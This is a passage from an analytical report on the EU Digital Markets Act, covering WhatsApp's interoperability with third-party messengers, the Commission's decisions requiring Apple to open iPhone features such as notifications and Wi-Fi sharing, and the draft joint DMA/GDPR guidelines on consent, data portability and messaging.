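Security researchers have warned since the legislature agreed on the DMA in 2022 that encryption between two companies' apps protects people less than encryption within one. The message is safe in transit, but the receiving app could store an unprotected copy or share the text. Meta concedes that its usual guarantee depends on controlling both apps, so for third-party chats it "cannot make the same promise". If Article 7(3) demanded an identical guarantee, no other company's app could connect and the duty would be meaningless. The more sensible reading is that the message must have the same protection in transit, while Meta deals with untrustworthy partners through its contract and Article 7(9).

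Verifying identity is another weak point. WhatsApp relies on Balsio's signature as proof that an address belongs to a user. An attacker who broke into Balsio's systems might obtain valid tokens and impersonate other people in messages to WhatsApp users. Users of any messenger already trust its operator in this way, but a third-party chat adds a second company that the WhatsApp user may know nothing about. The damage should be limited to the partner's own accounts, and Meta may vet partners before connecting them.

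Signal and Threema, two messengers known for collecting very little data, declined to connect because they did not want to lower their privacy standards. As the table shows, a Signal user who wrote to a WhatsApp contact would let Meta see who they were writing to and when, because encryption does not hide this. A messenger could respond by leaving the connection off by default and warning anyone who turns it on. But it would then have to maintain two levels of privacy in one app, and users who overlooked the warning would probably blame the messenger, so refusing is a reasonable choice for a company that sells privacy.

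For networks in which many organisations run their own servers, Meta wanted every server operator to sign a separate agreement. Meta has a fair argument that it cannot vet an operator without a contract, but the condition makes it very hard for an open network to join as a whole.

Telecom regulators were more concerned that the connected service would be too poor to attract anyone. BEREC (2025), which brings together the EU's national telecom regulators, examined both reference offers and found that users could not edit or delete sent messages or set a profile picture. Several companies interested in connecting also wanted their users to be able to chat on more than one device. BEREC accepted that extra devices give attackers more points of entry, but noted that WhatsApp offers its own users this feature and that a newer encryption standard, Messaging Layer Security, addresses the risk. It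 saw no technical reason for Meta to support only Android and iOS apps and exclude Windows, Linux and macOS. Meta would struggle to justify that exclusion under Article 7(9), since it offers WhatsApp on those systems itself.

### Two partners in 33 months

WhatsApp's duty began in March 2024, but the first connections came only in November 2025, when Meta's *Messaging Interoperability* (2025) announced BirdyChat and Haiket, a voice-based messenger. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026), written for the first review of the DMA, counts both as launched that month. Meta's compliance report of March 2026, however, described only BirdyChat as fully launched, with Haiket still in "advanced beta testing" (Meta, 2026). According to its blog, BirdyChat opened to professionals across the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland on 5 May 2026.

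On 4 December 2026 Meta began opening WhatsApp group chats to other apps. Balsio is the only one that supports them so far, and it limits mixed groups to 20 people. Members can exchange text, photos, videos and files, but Balsio users can only receive voice notes, not send them. Meta had updated its reference offer for groups on 6 September 2025, a day before the deadline, but people couldn't use the function until 15 months later. Meta had said that groups would follow once its partners were ready.

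Few figures show how many people use other apps to message WhatsApp users. Brussels Signal (2026) reported that BirdyChat had built a waiting list of around 50,000 people in six months before its full launch, but that measures interest in the app rather than its use for messaging WhatsApp users. Even if everyone on the list used it that way, they would be a tiny group compared with the users of Meta's system, which already handled over 100 billion messages a day in 2024.

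The Commission's staff conclude that the two launches confirm demand for interoperability, but that it is too soon to judge the effect of Article 7. The conclusion about demand is less well supported, because two start-ups in 33 months are weak evidence and various other messengers have expressed interest without connecting.

The legislature seems to have settled the legal conflict. The European Commission's *Annual report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) describes monitoring and close work with the companies on messaging in 2025, and mentions no formal proceeding over Article 7. Meta has not had to choose between the DMA and its users' encryption, because the DMA requires the encryption. But so few people use the connection that the safeguards have not been tested by a hard case, such as a partner that leaks data or a rival that Meta rejects on security grounds.

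The safeguards probably explain only part of the low take-up. Encryption makes entry harder for some rivals, and Meta's choice to make third-party chats opt-in reduces the number of people a newcomer can reach. MLex's *Meta’s interoperability offer needs WhatsApp users to give ‘active opt-in consent’* (2024) reported that BEREC was already unsure in June 2024 how users would give that consent. If one WhatsApp user in ten had opted in, a Balsio user with 50 contacts on WhatsApp could reach about five of them. The chance that four particular contacts could all join a group would be one in 10,000 if each had decided independently. Friends can ask each other to change the setting, so the real odds are better, but the newcomer still has to win people over one by one. An opt-out system would reach far more people but would expose users to strangers' messages from apps they never chose.

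Other causes are unrelated to the safeguards. Most people who want to write to WhatsApp users can install WhatsApp for free, and Euroconsumers' *Reimagining interoperability* (2025) points out that the benefits stay limited if messengers that are not gatekeepers have neither a reason nor a duty to take part. BEREC (2025) has proposed that the Commission consider extending Article 7 beyond end users to communications among all users, including businesses. The Commission expects group chats, and calls from September 2027, to make connecting more attractive. These changes would help a messenger that already wants to connect, but would not answer the privacy objections of Signal and Threema.

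## Apple's iPhone: may security and privacy justify refusing access?

Apple advertises the iPhone as the phone that protects its owner's data, but its exception in Article 6(7) covers only integrity, unlike Meta's exception for messaging. Apple disputes the conclusions the Commission draws from that difference. Two decisions of 19 March 2025 specify how Apple must open the iPhone and give the Commission's most detailed account of when a gatekeeper may refuse access.

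### What Apple must open

The Commission opened both proceedings on 19 September 2024, sent Apple its preliminary findings on 18 December, and adopted the decisions on 19 March 2025, the last day of the six-month period. Case DMA.100203 concerns devices that work with an iPhone, such as watches, headphones and televisions. The European Commission's *Summary of Commission Decision of 19 March 2025* (2025) reports Apple's estimate that most iPhones in the EU connect to such a device at some point. Apple's own accessories had a large advantage. For example, only an Apple Watch could show the pictures in a notification, and only Apple's devices could pair with an iPhone by being held near it.

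Apple must give other makers the same access to nine features. The European Commission's *Apple specification proceedings* page lists them with their deadlines.

| Feature | What other companies gain | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Notifications | Pictures, replies, and a choice of which apps' notifications appear | Test version by end of 2025, complete by 1 June 2026 |
| Proximity pairing | Set-up that starts when the device comes near the phone | Test version by end of 2025, complete by 1 June 2026 |
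| Automatic Wi-Fi connection | Names and passwords of networks saved on the phone | End of 2025, update by 1 June 2026 |
| Direct Wi-Fi link | A fast connection between phone and device without a router | iOS 26, with a newer standard later |
| NFC (short-range radio) | Sending card details to a payment ring, reading smart cards | End of 2025 |
| Audio switching | Headphones that jump to whichever device is playing | 1 June 2026, one function by 1 June 2027 |
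| Background execution | Companion apps that keep working off screen | Partly by end of 2025, complete by end of 2026 |
| Close-range file transfer | Alternatives to AirDrop | Partly by 1 June 2026, complete by end of 2026 |
| Media casting | Alternatives to AirPlay | End of 2026 |

Access must be free and work as well as Apple's own, and when Apple improves one of these features for itself, it must give other makers the improvement too.

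According to the European Commission's staff paper of April 2026, Apple had opened pairing, better notifications, NFC and the direct Wi-Fi link by December 2025. The paper lists automatic Wi-Fi connection among the features due during 2026, although that feature's main deadline was the end of 2025. The staff may have meant the update due in June.

### How Apple must handle a refusal

Case DMA.100204 covers the many iPhone and iPad features outside the list of nine. Apple opens these only when a developer asks. Wavesblog's *Biting into better interoperability?* (2025) quotes the Commission's objections that requests cause delay, that developers have to guess which features exist and may have to reveal their plans, and that a gatekeeper with a motive to refuse stays in control. The Commission still accepted a request process for existing features because Apple had not designed them for outsiders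 to use. It expects Apple to build access into new features from the start.

The decision sets a timetable for each request:

1. The developer can ask Apple how iOS provides a feature to Apple's own products, and then files a request.
2. Apple decides within 20 working days whether the request is eligible, and sends a project plan within 40.
3. Apple develops the solution in 6, 12 or 18 months, depending on difficulty, and releases it within 24 months at most.
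4. If Apple refuses, it must give its reasons immediately and notify the Commission. The developer has 15 working days to appeal to Apple's Interoperability Request Review Board, which has 30 working days to decide.
5. A developer who still disagrees can ask for conciliation by an independent expert, which takes up to three months. Apple pays the costs of small and medium-sized firms.

The expert's recommendation binds only if both sides accept it, so nobody in this procedure can overrule Apple. A developer who loses must either persuade the Commission to open a case or go to a national court. Apple received 102 requests between 9 May and 31 December 2025 and had released solutions for 22 of them by the time of its 2026 compliance report. Google had released none in response to more than 50 requests.

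Trusted Future's *DMA 6.7 Interoperability Requests Received by Apple Since May 20, 2025* (2025) reproduces Apple's public log up to mid-August 2025. Apple refused one of the logged requests, made in May 2025 by the makers of iSH, an app that runs Linux programs on an iPhone, on integrity grounds. They had asked for just-in-time compilation, which lets an app write and execute new machine code while it runs. This would make iSH two to five times faster on average, but the phone would run code Apple has never checked. Apple allows just-in-time compilation only in browsers, including other companies' browsers.

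Apple refused within a month. It said the request fell outside Article 6(7) because it offers no comparable app of its own, and that the technique posed integrity risks Apple could not effectively reduce. The integrity argument is serious, because running unchecked code affects the operating system itself. But iSH had offered to work under tighter restrictions than browsers do, and Apple did not explain in its answer why that would be insufficient.

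The argument about scope depends on how narrowly the feature is defined. If it is "just-in-time compilation", Apple's Safari browser uses it, so iSH may request it. If it is "just-in-time compilation for apps like iSH", Apple doesn't use it and has no duty to provide it. In the connected-devices decision, the Commission rejected limits on use cases, which supports iSH's broader definition.

### Three exceptions with different wording

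Three clauses of the DMA let a gatekeeper protect its product while opening it to third parties. All three require any protective measure to be strictly necessary and proportionate, but each clause protects something different.

| Article | Who gets access | What the gatekeeper may protect |
|---|---|---|
| 6(4) | Rival apps and app stores | Integrity of the hardware or operating system; also security, through settings that users choose and that are not switched on by default |
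| 6(7) | Rival devices and services that use the system's features | Integrity of the operating system, virtual assistant, hardware or software features |
| 7(9) | Rival messengers | Integrity, security and privacy of the messaging service |

When a law mentions privacy in one article but not in another, courts usually assume the omission was deliberate. The Commission also relies on the drafting history. It found that lawmakers had considered cyber security and data protection as justifications under Article 6(7), but rejected them and settled on "integrity only" (paragraph 103, as quoted in Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate*, 2026).

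The Commission's reading still lets Apple make many of its security arguments. In computer security, integrity usually means that a system works as intended and that nobody has tampered with it. Malware that rewrites part of iOS compromises integrity on any definition. But a watch maker that reads a user's messages and sells what it learns does not alter iOS, so the reading weakens Apple's privacy arguments most.

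The Commission also limits the reasons Apple may give for refusing access. A gatekeeper cannot refuse a company merely because it is not the gatekeeper and "therefore cannot be trusted", the Commission wrote in paragraphs 112 and 113, since trust is a subjective judgment that nobody else can verify. Without verifiability, a gatekeeper "retains broad discretion to abuse its power" (paragraph 122). A rule that every device must encrypt its connection meets this requirement, because any laboratory can check it. *Apple’s EU interoperability order founded on narrow view of ecosystem ‘integrity’* (Crofts, 2025) describes the result as a narrow stance on when risks justify an exemption.

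The Commission went further in paragraphs 66, 75 and 603, writing that Article 6(7) does not limit which companies, products or uses may benefit, as long as Apple has or uses the feature itself. It added that the gatekeeper may not choose among them and that the law does not require examining each company's circumstances.

This reading of Article 6(7) is most open to challenge where it requires protective measures to treat careful and careless companies alike. The provision does not state that requirement, and some facts about a company can be verified, such as a fine for losing its users' data. The Commission was itself more flexible in July 2026, when it let Google require certification before AI assistants could use the most sensitive Android features. Wolters Kluwer's article calls this a blatant contradiction, but says the likelier explanation is that the Commission considers AI agents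 riskier than headphones, rather than a change of principle.

### Apple's case

Apple objects most strongly to sharing two kinds of data. It says the Commission has forced it to let other companies collect the complete content of users' notifications and a full history of their Wi-Fi passwords, which even Apple cannot access. Notifications can contain private messages, bank alerts and medical test results. Many messages are encrypted on the way to the phone, but a notification shows the readable text. The names of saved Wi-Fi networks can reveal where a person works and which hotels and hospitals they have visited.

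Permission from the iPhone's owner doesn't fully solve the privacy problem. The person who wrote the message never agreed to let a watch maker read it, and many people tap "allow" without reading. The GDPR applies to the watch maker, but enforcement is often slow. MacRumors' *Apple Warns of Privacy Risks in EU's DMA Interoperability Requirements* (2024) mentions that the Irish authority had just fined Meta €251 million over a 2018 breach that affected three million accounts in Europe. Nobody can retrieve the leaked data by then, whereas Apple can stop data from leaving the phone.

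Apple singled out Meta in December 2024, saying that Meta had made 15 interoperability requests, more than any other company, and that granting all of them would let Meta's apps read every message and email on a user's phone. The Commission did not order Apple to grant them all. The nine features do not give device makers general access to a user's email, although notifications usually include the sender and opening words of a new email.

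Apple also questions whether the Commission was qualified to judge. At a public workshop on its compliance, it complained that officials had set the measures without consulting experts in cybersecurity, data protection or telecommunications, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Apple's Second DMA Compliance Workshop*. The Commission was free to decide without them, but this is one of Apple's better points, because an opinion from the data protection authorities would have made the measures much easier to defend, even if they are sound. The think tank ICLE argued during the consultation that gatekeepers need more time to design and test solutions that balance competition with security.

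### The replies

The European Commission says in *Commission provides guidance under Digital Markets Act* (2025) that its measures fully respect users' privacy and security and the integrity of Apple's systems. For Wi-Fi data, the Commission allows Apple to apply the same user controls and permissions that it uses for its own devices. The GDPR still binds every company that receives the data.

The change to notifications is smaller than Apple's description suggests. Other companies' watches could already show the text of notifications, with the user's permission. The decision adds pictures and replies, and lets users choose which apps' notifications go to the device. This can improve privacy, because users can keep messages from a bank or clinic off the watch.

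Device makers want to compete on equal terms. Zepp, a maker of smart watches and fitness bands, asked Apple in May 2025 to let its devices offer the same user experience as the Apple Watch. Meta, which sells smart glasses and headsets, responded to Apple's 2024 warning by saying that Apple's privacy arguments had no basis in reality. Meta's claim is too sweeping, since the data is plainly sensitive, but Apple also profits from the restrictions it defends, because a customer whose headphones work well only with an iPhone is less likely to switch to another brand of phone.

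Several digital-rights groups, which usually campaign for more privacy, have sided with the Commission. During the consultation, Article 19 (2025), a free-expression organisation, accepted that Article 6(7) leaves some room for security and integrity but was more worried about delay. Developers had reported that gatekeepers left a field off the request form and then refused the request for lack of information. In October 2025, Article 19 (2025) and the German civil-liberties group GFF filed a complaint over Apple's restrictions on other companies' apps and app stores, calling the restrictions neither strictly necessary nor proportionate. Budington (2026), in *European Court*, a post for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, argues that interoperability lets users, rather than the maker of their device, decide which product serves them best.

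These groups show that people can care about privacy and still reject Apple's position. They don't show that any particular interface is safe, which has to be assessed separately for each feature.

### Wi-Fi passwords and the strict necessity test

Under the decision, for example, a new smart speaker can obtain from the iPhone the name, password and security settings of each saved Wi-Fi network, and whether the network broadcasts its name. The speaker then connects automatically wherever the phone would. Suppose Apple refused to share any of this information with other makers.

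Apple would first have to show that sharing threatens the integrity of iOS or the phone. If the speaker's maker uses network names to work out where people go, that violates their privacy, but the phone works as before. On the Commission's reading, the exception doesn't apply, and the maker's conduct has to be dealt with under the GDPR. If a criminal steals the passwords, the immediate danger is to the user's home network. Apple could argue that an intruder on that network might then attack the phone, but this is an indirect integrity argument, because phones are built to withstand untrusted networks in cafés and airports.

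Suppose a court accepted it anyway. Apple would have to show that a complete refusal was strictly necessary, meaning that no milder measure would work. It has several to choose from:

- ask the user before sharing, and allow a separate choice for each network;
- share only networks that the phone joins after the speaker is paired;
- encrypt the passwords so that the speaker can use them but its maker's app and servers cannot read them.

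Encryption would address most of the concern about stolen passwords and still let the speaker connect. It would be hard to call a refusal strictly necessary unless Apple could show that encryption doesn't work.

Proportionality compares the benefit of a measure with the harm to interoperability. If Apple shared no Wi-Fi networks, someone with three devices from other makers and five regular networks might have to enter a password 15 times, while an Apple Watch owner would enter none. If Apple shared only new networks, that person would have a little typing to do at the start, but the history of past visits would stay private. This limit could well be proportionate, but the Commission also requires equal treatment. If an Apple Watch receives the whole history without a prompt, Apple cannot impose the prompt or the limit only on other companies' devices.

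Article 6(7) gives rivals only what the gatekeeper's own products have, so Apple could also comply by no longer sharing old networks with its own watches and withholding them from rivals too. If Apple really considers the data too sensitive to share, this would be consistent. It would inconvenience Apple's customers and give rivals nothing new, but it would remove Apple's advantage.

### Asking for waivers and holding features back

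Apple first asked the Commission to waive the measures on five of the nine features, citing data protection, security and intellectual property. The five were notifications, proximity pairing, audio switching, the direct Wi-Fi link and automatic Wi-Fi connection. The Commission refused on 4 August 2025. Agence Europe's *European Commission rejects Apple’s requests for annulment of interoperability decisions* reports that the Commission published the refusal on 19 September. According to heise's *Apple fails with DMA emergency brake*, the Commission called Apple's arguments "generic and hypothetical".

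The waiver clause was for exceptional circumstances, and MLex's *Apple sees EU Commission reject waiver request* (2025) reports that the Commission thought Apple was merely trying to undo most of the original decision. That objection is fair, since Apple had raised the same risks before the decision, so the Commission did not have to weigh them again. *Apple rails at EU regulator's rejection of interoperability waiver request* (Crofts, 2025) reports Apple's complaint that the regulator kept rejecting its privacy and security concerns.

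Apple has also released some features later in the EU than elsewhere, or not at all. In June 2024 it announced that it would hold back Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, and iPhone Mirroring, which shows and controls the phone on a Mac, blaming the DMA's interoperability rules. Apple Intelligence reached iPhones in the EU at the end of March 2025, about five months after its US launch. In September 2025 iPhone Mirroring was still missing, and Apple also held back live translation through AirPods and new location functions in iOS 26. Live translation arrived in the EU that December.

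Apple says it needs time to build these features so that other companies' products can use them safely. It released live translation after about three months, which fits that explanation. Apple also said it had found no secure way to open iPhone Mirroring to other companies' devices, which is plausible because whoever controls the mirrored screen can see and do almost anything on the phone. But the delays also put pressure on the Commission, since customers notice a missing feature much sooner than they notice better support for other brands. Greg Joswiak, Apple's marketing chief, said that regulators wanted to "take the magic away" from Apple's products.

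The DMA gives the Commission little power to respond when Apple withholds features from the EU. Article 6(7) requires a gatekeeper to open features that it offers or uses, but does not require it to launch them. Article 13(6) forbids a gatekeeper to degrade its service for people who use their rights under the DMA, but Apple withholds the features from everyone in the EU, including people who own only Apple products. A delay is easier to challenge if Apple releases a feature for its own devices and makes other companies wait. For the nine features covered by the decision, that would breach it.

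### The court challenges

When Apple challenged its designation as a gatekeeper, it also asked the General Court, the EU's lower court, to free iOS from the interoperability duty in Article 6(7). Apple considered the duty disproportionate and a violation of its right to property under the Charter, according to PPC Land's *Apple loses App Store and iOS gatekeeper appeal at EU court*. The court dismissed all of Apple's actions on 8 July 2026. SCL's *General Court backs Apple gatekeeper designation under the DMA* reports that the court did not rule on whether Article 6(7) is lawful, because the provision was neither the legal basis of the designation nor directly linked to it.

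Apple filed separate challenges to the two specification decisions, T-354/25 and T-359/25, on 30 May 2025. It argues that the Commission exceeded its powers, breached the Charter, and made errors in the measures on Wi-Fi, audio switching and pairing, according to MLex's *Apple appeals EU Commission decision on interoperability under DMA* (2025). In May 2026 the court allowed the Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE) to intervene for the Commission in T-359/25, according to FSFE's *Apple vs. EU Commission* (2026). The challenge was still open on 24 July 2026, according to FSFE's *Legal Corner* (2026).

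Apple's attack on Article 6(7) failed in July for a reason that should not apply here, since the Commission adopted both decisions specifically to implement that article. The claim that the Commission exceeded its powers looks weak as a general objection, because Article 8(2) expressly allows it to specify measures under Article 6(7). Apple has a better chance of showing that a particular technical measure goes further than equal access requires.

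The Charter argument on privacy will probably depend on how far the court thinks other laws already protect privacy. If Article 6(7) of the DMA were the only rule that applied, a reading that ignored data protection would be hard to reconcile with Article 8 of the Charter. But Article 8(1) of the DMA requires Apple to carry out its duties in line with the GDPR. The Commission can therefore argue that it has left privacy to the GDPR and has only prevented Apple from using privacy as a reason to refuse access. To rebut this, Apple would need to identify a measure that it cannot implement without itself breaching the GDPR, because a risk that the recipient will misuse the data is weaker evidence.

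Filing a challenge does not suspend a decision, so Apple has to comply while it waits. The General Court took more than two and a half years to decide on the designation of iOS. At that pace, it would rule on the specification decisions in late 2027 or later, after the last deadline for the nine features on 1 June 2027.

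## The joint guidelines on the DMA and the GDPR: settling conflicts in advance

Apple may have to wait until late 2027 to learn whether the courts accept its view of the iPhone decisions. Guidelines can settle some disputes sooner because companies learn in advance how the authorities read the law. On 10 September 2024, the Commission and the EDPB announced that they would write their first joint guidelines, on the DMA and the GDPR. *A view from Brussels*, Roccia's opinion piece for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, describes the project as a response to growing friction between EU laws.

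The two institutions published a draft on 9 October 2025 and took comments until 4 December. The European Commission's *Commission and EDPB publish contributions to the consultation* (2026) reports over 100 submissions and gives the last quarter of 2026 as the date for the final text. A spokesperson repeated in May that it would appear by the end of the year, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission to publish guidelines on relationship between DMA and GDPR* (2026). Neither institution appeared to have published the final text by 5 December 2026, so only the draft is available, and the final text may differ.

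### How the draft reconciles the two laws

The draft guidelines (EDPB and European Commission, 2025) take their method from a 2018 judgment about access to documents on fisheries control. The General Court held that if neither of two regulations has priority, authorities must apply each in a way compatible with the other. Under the draft, a gatekeeper that could satisfy the GDPR through several measures should therefore choose the one that interferes least with the DMA's aims. The draft spells this out for app distribution and, in similar terms, for search data. When anonymising data, for instance, the gatekeeper should use the weakest anonymisation that protects people well enough, even if stronger versions would still leave the data useful.

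In the joint guidelines, the Commission alone is responsible for interpreting the DMA, and the EDPB alone for interpreting the GDPR, including GDPR terms that appear in the DMA. When the Commission enforces a DMA duty that depends on consent, it therefore relies on the EDPB's explanation of consent.

The draft also fills part of the gap that the CJEU left in the Meta case. The Commission accepts that it must consult data protection authorities when a DMA case requires it to examine GDPR compliance, and those authorities must consult the Commission in the reverse situation. The Commission's contact is normally the lead authority. But the draft leaves open whether the Commission must follow an earlier decision by that authority, as national competition authorities must.

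### What guidelines bind

Guidelines cannot create duties. The Commission can fine a gatekeeper for breaching the DMA, and a data protection authority can fine it for breaching the GDPR, but nobody can fine it merely for ignoring the guidelines. Courts may also interpret both laws differently from the guidelines, and the draft expressly states that it does not affect their case law.

The guidelines matter more to the authorities that issue them. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), a cartel case, the CJEU held that the Commission cannot depart from its own published rules of practice in an individual case without giving reasons compatible with equal treatment. A gatekeeper that followed the final guidelines would therefore have a good defence if the Commission later departed from them without explanation. EDPB guidelines do not formally bind national data protection authorities, but those authorities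 sit on the board that adopts them. An authority that departs from the guidelines in a cross-border case may face objections from the others, and the EDPB can settle the dispute with a binding decision.

The joint guidelines are still a draft, but they have already influenced a case. In May 2026 the EDPB's chair, Talus (2026), sent the Commission comments on its plans for Google's search data, welcoming its efforts to put the joint guidance into practice and asking it to monitor the results closely.

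### Consent, and Meta's "pay or consent" model

Article 5(2) of the DMA requires a gatekeeper to obtain users' consent before it combines their data across its services or uses data from other companies' sites and apps for advertising. Under the draft guidelines, the gatekeeper must offer a less personalised but equivalent service to people who refuse, with the same functions and conditions of access. The quality of that service may be lower only where this results directly from the missing data. The consent must also be valid under the GDPR, with a separate choice for each purpose. The draft treats personalised content, personalised advertising and service development as different purposes.

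A gatekeeper cannot replace this consent with a contract or its own "legitimate interests", two grounds that the GDPR accepts in other situations. It can process data without consent where a law requires it, for example to detect fraud. If a user refuses consent, the gatekeeper may not ask again for the same purpose within a year, but it may do so if the user only closes the window. The law firm Taylor Wessing discusses AI training as one of the affected practices. A gatekeeper that combined data from two services to train a model would probably need consent for service development, separate from any consent to advertising.

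Meta's "pay or consent" model did not meet the first condition. From November 2023, Meta asked EU users of Facebook and Instagram to either accept personalised advertising based on combined data or pay monthly for a version without ads. In April 2024 the EDPB concluded in an opinion on the GDPR that large platforms offering only those two options would in most cases fail to obtain valid consent. On 23 April 2025 the Commission found that Meta's model breached Article 5(2) of the DMA and fined the company €200 million. It held that if the service is free for people who consent, the alternative should in principle be free too.

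Here both laws push the company towards a free version with less personalised advertising, although the DMA goes further. In its 2023 Meta judgment, the CJEU accepted that a platform might, if necessary, charge "an appropriate fee" to people who refuse consent, and Meta relied on those words. The GDPR may therefore allow a fee where the DMA normally does not. The two laws do not conflict on this point, because a free alternative satisfies both.

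In its submission on the draft, the consumer organisation BEUC (2025) drew on the EDPB's opinion to stress that platforms must respect all the GDPR's principles, not only the rules on consent. It has also raised concerns that Meta's amended model breaches EU consumer law, a question that neither the draft nor the opinion was meant to settle.

### Apps, and the missing article on interoperability

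Article 6(4) of the DMA requires gatekeepers to let users install apps and app stores from other companies. Under the draft guidelines, the maker of the operating system and the developer of an app are normally each responsible for their own use of personal data. The gatekeeper therefore may not dictate whether, when or how a developer asks for consent, or what the developer does with data afterwards. It may let users limit an app's access to their location, photos or contacts, provided it offers the same choices for its own services and treats those services no more leniently.

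Apple's tracking prompt, over which the French and Italian competition authorities fined the company, is a harder case. If an app uses an advertising identifier that the gatekeeper supplies, the app's developer and the gatekeeper may be jointly responsible and may need to agree on the consent request. Apple's prompt controls access to such an identifier, so Apple could argue for some say over the wording. It would have more trouble defending a prompt that is more burdensome than the one for its own services.

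The draft also gives gatekeepers a way to justify protections that the exceptions in Article 6(4) do not cover. For example, requiring apps to encrypt their network connections may have little to do with the integrity of the phone, but the GDPR may oblige the gatekeeper to require it, and Article 8(1) of the DMA requires gatekeepers to comply with the GDPR. To stop companies from using this as a general excuse, the two institutions expect them to keep a complete list of their measures. For each one, the gatekeeper must name the legal provision behind it and explain why a milder measure would not work.

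This reasoning would be very useful for the iPhone, but the draft has no section on Article 6(7). The two institutions say they focused on duties that overlap significantly with the GDPR. That is a weak reason for leaving out Article 6(7), because more than six months before the draft came out, the Commission had ordered Apple to share notifications and saved Wi-Fi networks, both of which contain personal data. A gatekeeper could apply the guidance on apps by analogy, since Article 8(1) covers every DMA duty, but it could not be sure the Commission would agree.

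### Moving personal data: a worked example

Article 6(9) of the DMA entitles users to have their data sent to another service free of charge and, if they wish, continuously. The GDPR already contains a narrower right to data portability, which covers only data about the person who asks, and only if the company processes the data on the basis of consent or a contract. The DMA's right also covers data about other people that the user supplied or generated, such as a chat history containing messages from friends who never agreed to its transfer.

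The draft guidelines treat the DMA duty to transfer data as a legal obligation, which is one of the GDPR's grounds for processing data, so the gatekeeper doesn't need consent from a user's friends to transfer data about them. The gatekeeper has to hand over the data safely, and the recipient is responsible for what happens afterwards. The transfer doesn't include conclusions the gatekeeper has drawn about a user, such as a guess at their interests.

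Suppose a woman asks a social network to send her photos and messages, past and future, to a new album app. Under the draft, the network would have to do the following:

1. Check that the request comes from her. If she is signed in, it should not normally ask for more proof. It should keep a record of the authorisation she gave the app.
2. Establish who runs the app. It may also ask whether the data will go to a country outside the European Economic Area (EEA) whose data protection the Commission has not recognised as adequate. If so, it should explain the risks and obtain her explicit consent.
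3. Let her choose the types of data, the period they cover and how long the transfers continue, on a screen that does not steer her either way.
4. Offer a tool for leaving out other people's data, and warn that whoever requests such data is responsible for it. Friends whom the network has already identified should be able to see on a dashboard who has received their data.
5. Send the data securely and keep them up to date. It should not impose its own security standards on what the app does next.
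The network may also send her periodic reminders, especially if the transfers run for a year or longer, but no more than once every three months, and she can switch them off. It may not refuse because it dislikes the app's business purpose. Nor should it ask how the app complies with the GDPR, whether an authority has taken action against it, or whether it has suffered a data breach.

Article 6(10) gives businesses a similar right to data from their dealings with customers on a platform. A hotel could ask a booking platform for data about its own guests, but it would receive personal data only if those guests consented. The platform would have to provide a consent screen that is no more burdensome than the one it uses for itself, and an easy way to withdraw consent. It must check that a guest has consented, but the hotel and the data protection authorities are responsible for assessing whether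 that consent is valid.

### Messaging

For messaging under Article 7, the draft supports Meta's opt-in system, in which WhatsApp users must choose to allow chats with a particular service before people on that service can contact them. To make this choice easier to notice, the two institutions suggest that gatekeepers tell users whenever a new service connects. Gatekeepers could ask users to choose during sign-up or a software update, or when someone on the other service first tries to message them.

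The draft also gives a partial answer on identifiers. If users agree and the two companies adopt a common naming system, exchanging each user's identifiers might count as strictly necessary. This covers the exchange between the companies but does not settle whether every member of a mixed group needs to see everyone's phone number or email address.

The DMA protects only users in the EU, so a messaging provider might want to track people's location to check who qualifies. Under the draft, regular use of a phone number from a member state is enough to show that someone qualifies. If a location check is necessary, a country-level estimate should be enough, and the gatekeeper should generally record only whether the user is in the EU.

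### Objections to the draft

According to the Commission, respondents broadly supported the project. CIPL (2025), a privacy think tank with corporate members, welcomed the cooperation between the two institutions. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), also a think tank, was much more critical in its *Comments on the interplay of the EU DMA and the GDPR*. Its objections largely match the interests of gatekeepers, but several are strong.

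ICLE predicts many more consent pop-ups, just as the Commission is trying to reduce cookie banners. The draft guidelines tell gatekeepers to merge requests that serve the same purpose under both laws, but users would still face a separate choice for each purpose. Bundling all the purposes into one button would reduce the clicks but make the consent invalid under the GDPR. A gatekeeper can avoid these pop-ups by keeping people's data separate, because it needs this consent only to combine the data.

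ICLE's objection to the portability rules is more serious. It imagines an app that promises to make a video of the user's friendships. The user sees the social network's familiar permission screen, clicks "Allow", and gives a criminal years of private messages and photos, along with real-time access to new ones. ICLE compares this to the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a Facebook app harvested data about millions of people, but points out that the DMA would expose private messages and photos too.

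ICLE overstates its case when it claims that the draft prevents gatekeepers from warning users. A neutral screen can contain accurate information about risks, and the draft requires warnings about other people's data and about transfers to some countries. The draft also requires gatekeepers to verify that users have authorised the recipient, but that would not stop the fraud in ICLE's example, because the user did authorise the app.

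ICLE is right to oppose the ban on asking about a recipient's compliance record. The draft justifies the ban by saying that past breaches are not necessarily an indicator of future compliance. But a risk factor can be relevant without being certain to predict a breach, and banks consider past fraud even though some fraudsters reform. The two institutions have a legitimate worry that a gatekeeper could use the question to exclude rivals over trivial infringements. A narrower rule would address this by letting gatekeepers block a recipient whom a court or data protection authority has ordered to stop processing such data, so the gatekeeper would not make the judgment itself.

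ICLE also points out that the draft is stricter about search data, where the Commission may require contracts, audits and a power to cut off companies that break the rules. Users choose to move their own accounts but don't choose to share their searches with another search engine, which partly justifies the difference. That justification doesn't extend to friends whose messages are in the account, because they didn't choose to have them moved.

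Finally, ICLE argues that telling gatekeepers to pick the GDPR measure that least affects the DMA puts the DMA first. This argument is less convincing, because the rule applies only among measures that are effective under the GDPR and so never permits a breach. But ICLE reasonably asks whether the Commission would likewise have to choose the DMA measure that least affects privacy when several would open the market equally well. The draft warns against using either law to weaken the other, but it develops the rule in detail only for gatekeepers. Explicitly applying it to the Commission's own specification decisions would make the claim that the two laws rank equally easier to believe.

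### Guidelines on other laws

The EDPB has finished similar guidelines on the Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates how online platforms deal with illegal content, advertising and risks to their users. It adopted a first version on 11 September 2025, received 33 contributions and adopted the final version on 17 September 2026. Respondents welcomed the confirmation that the DSA and the GDPR have equal rank, and public authorities asked for help in avoiding conflicting enforcement (EDPB, 2026).

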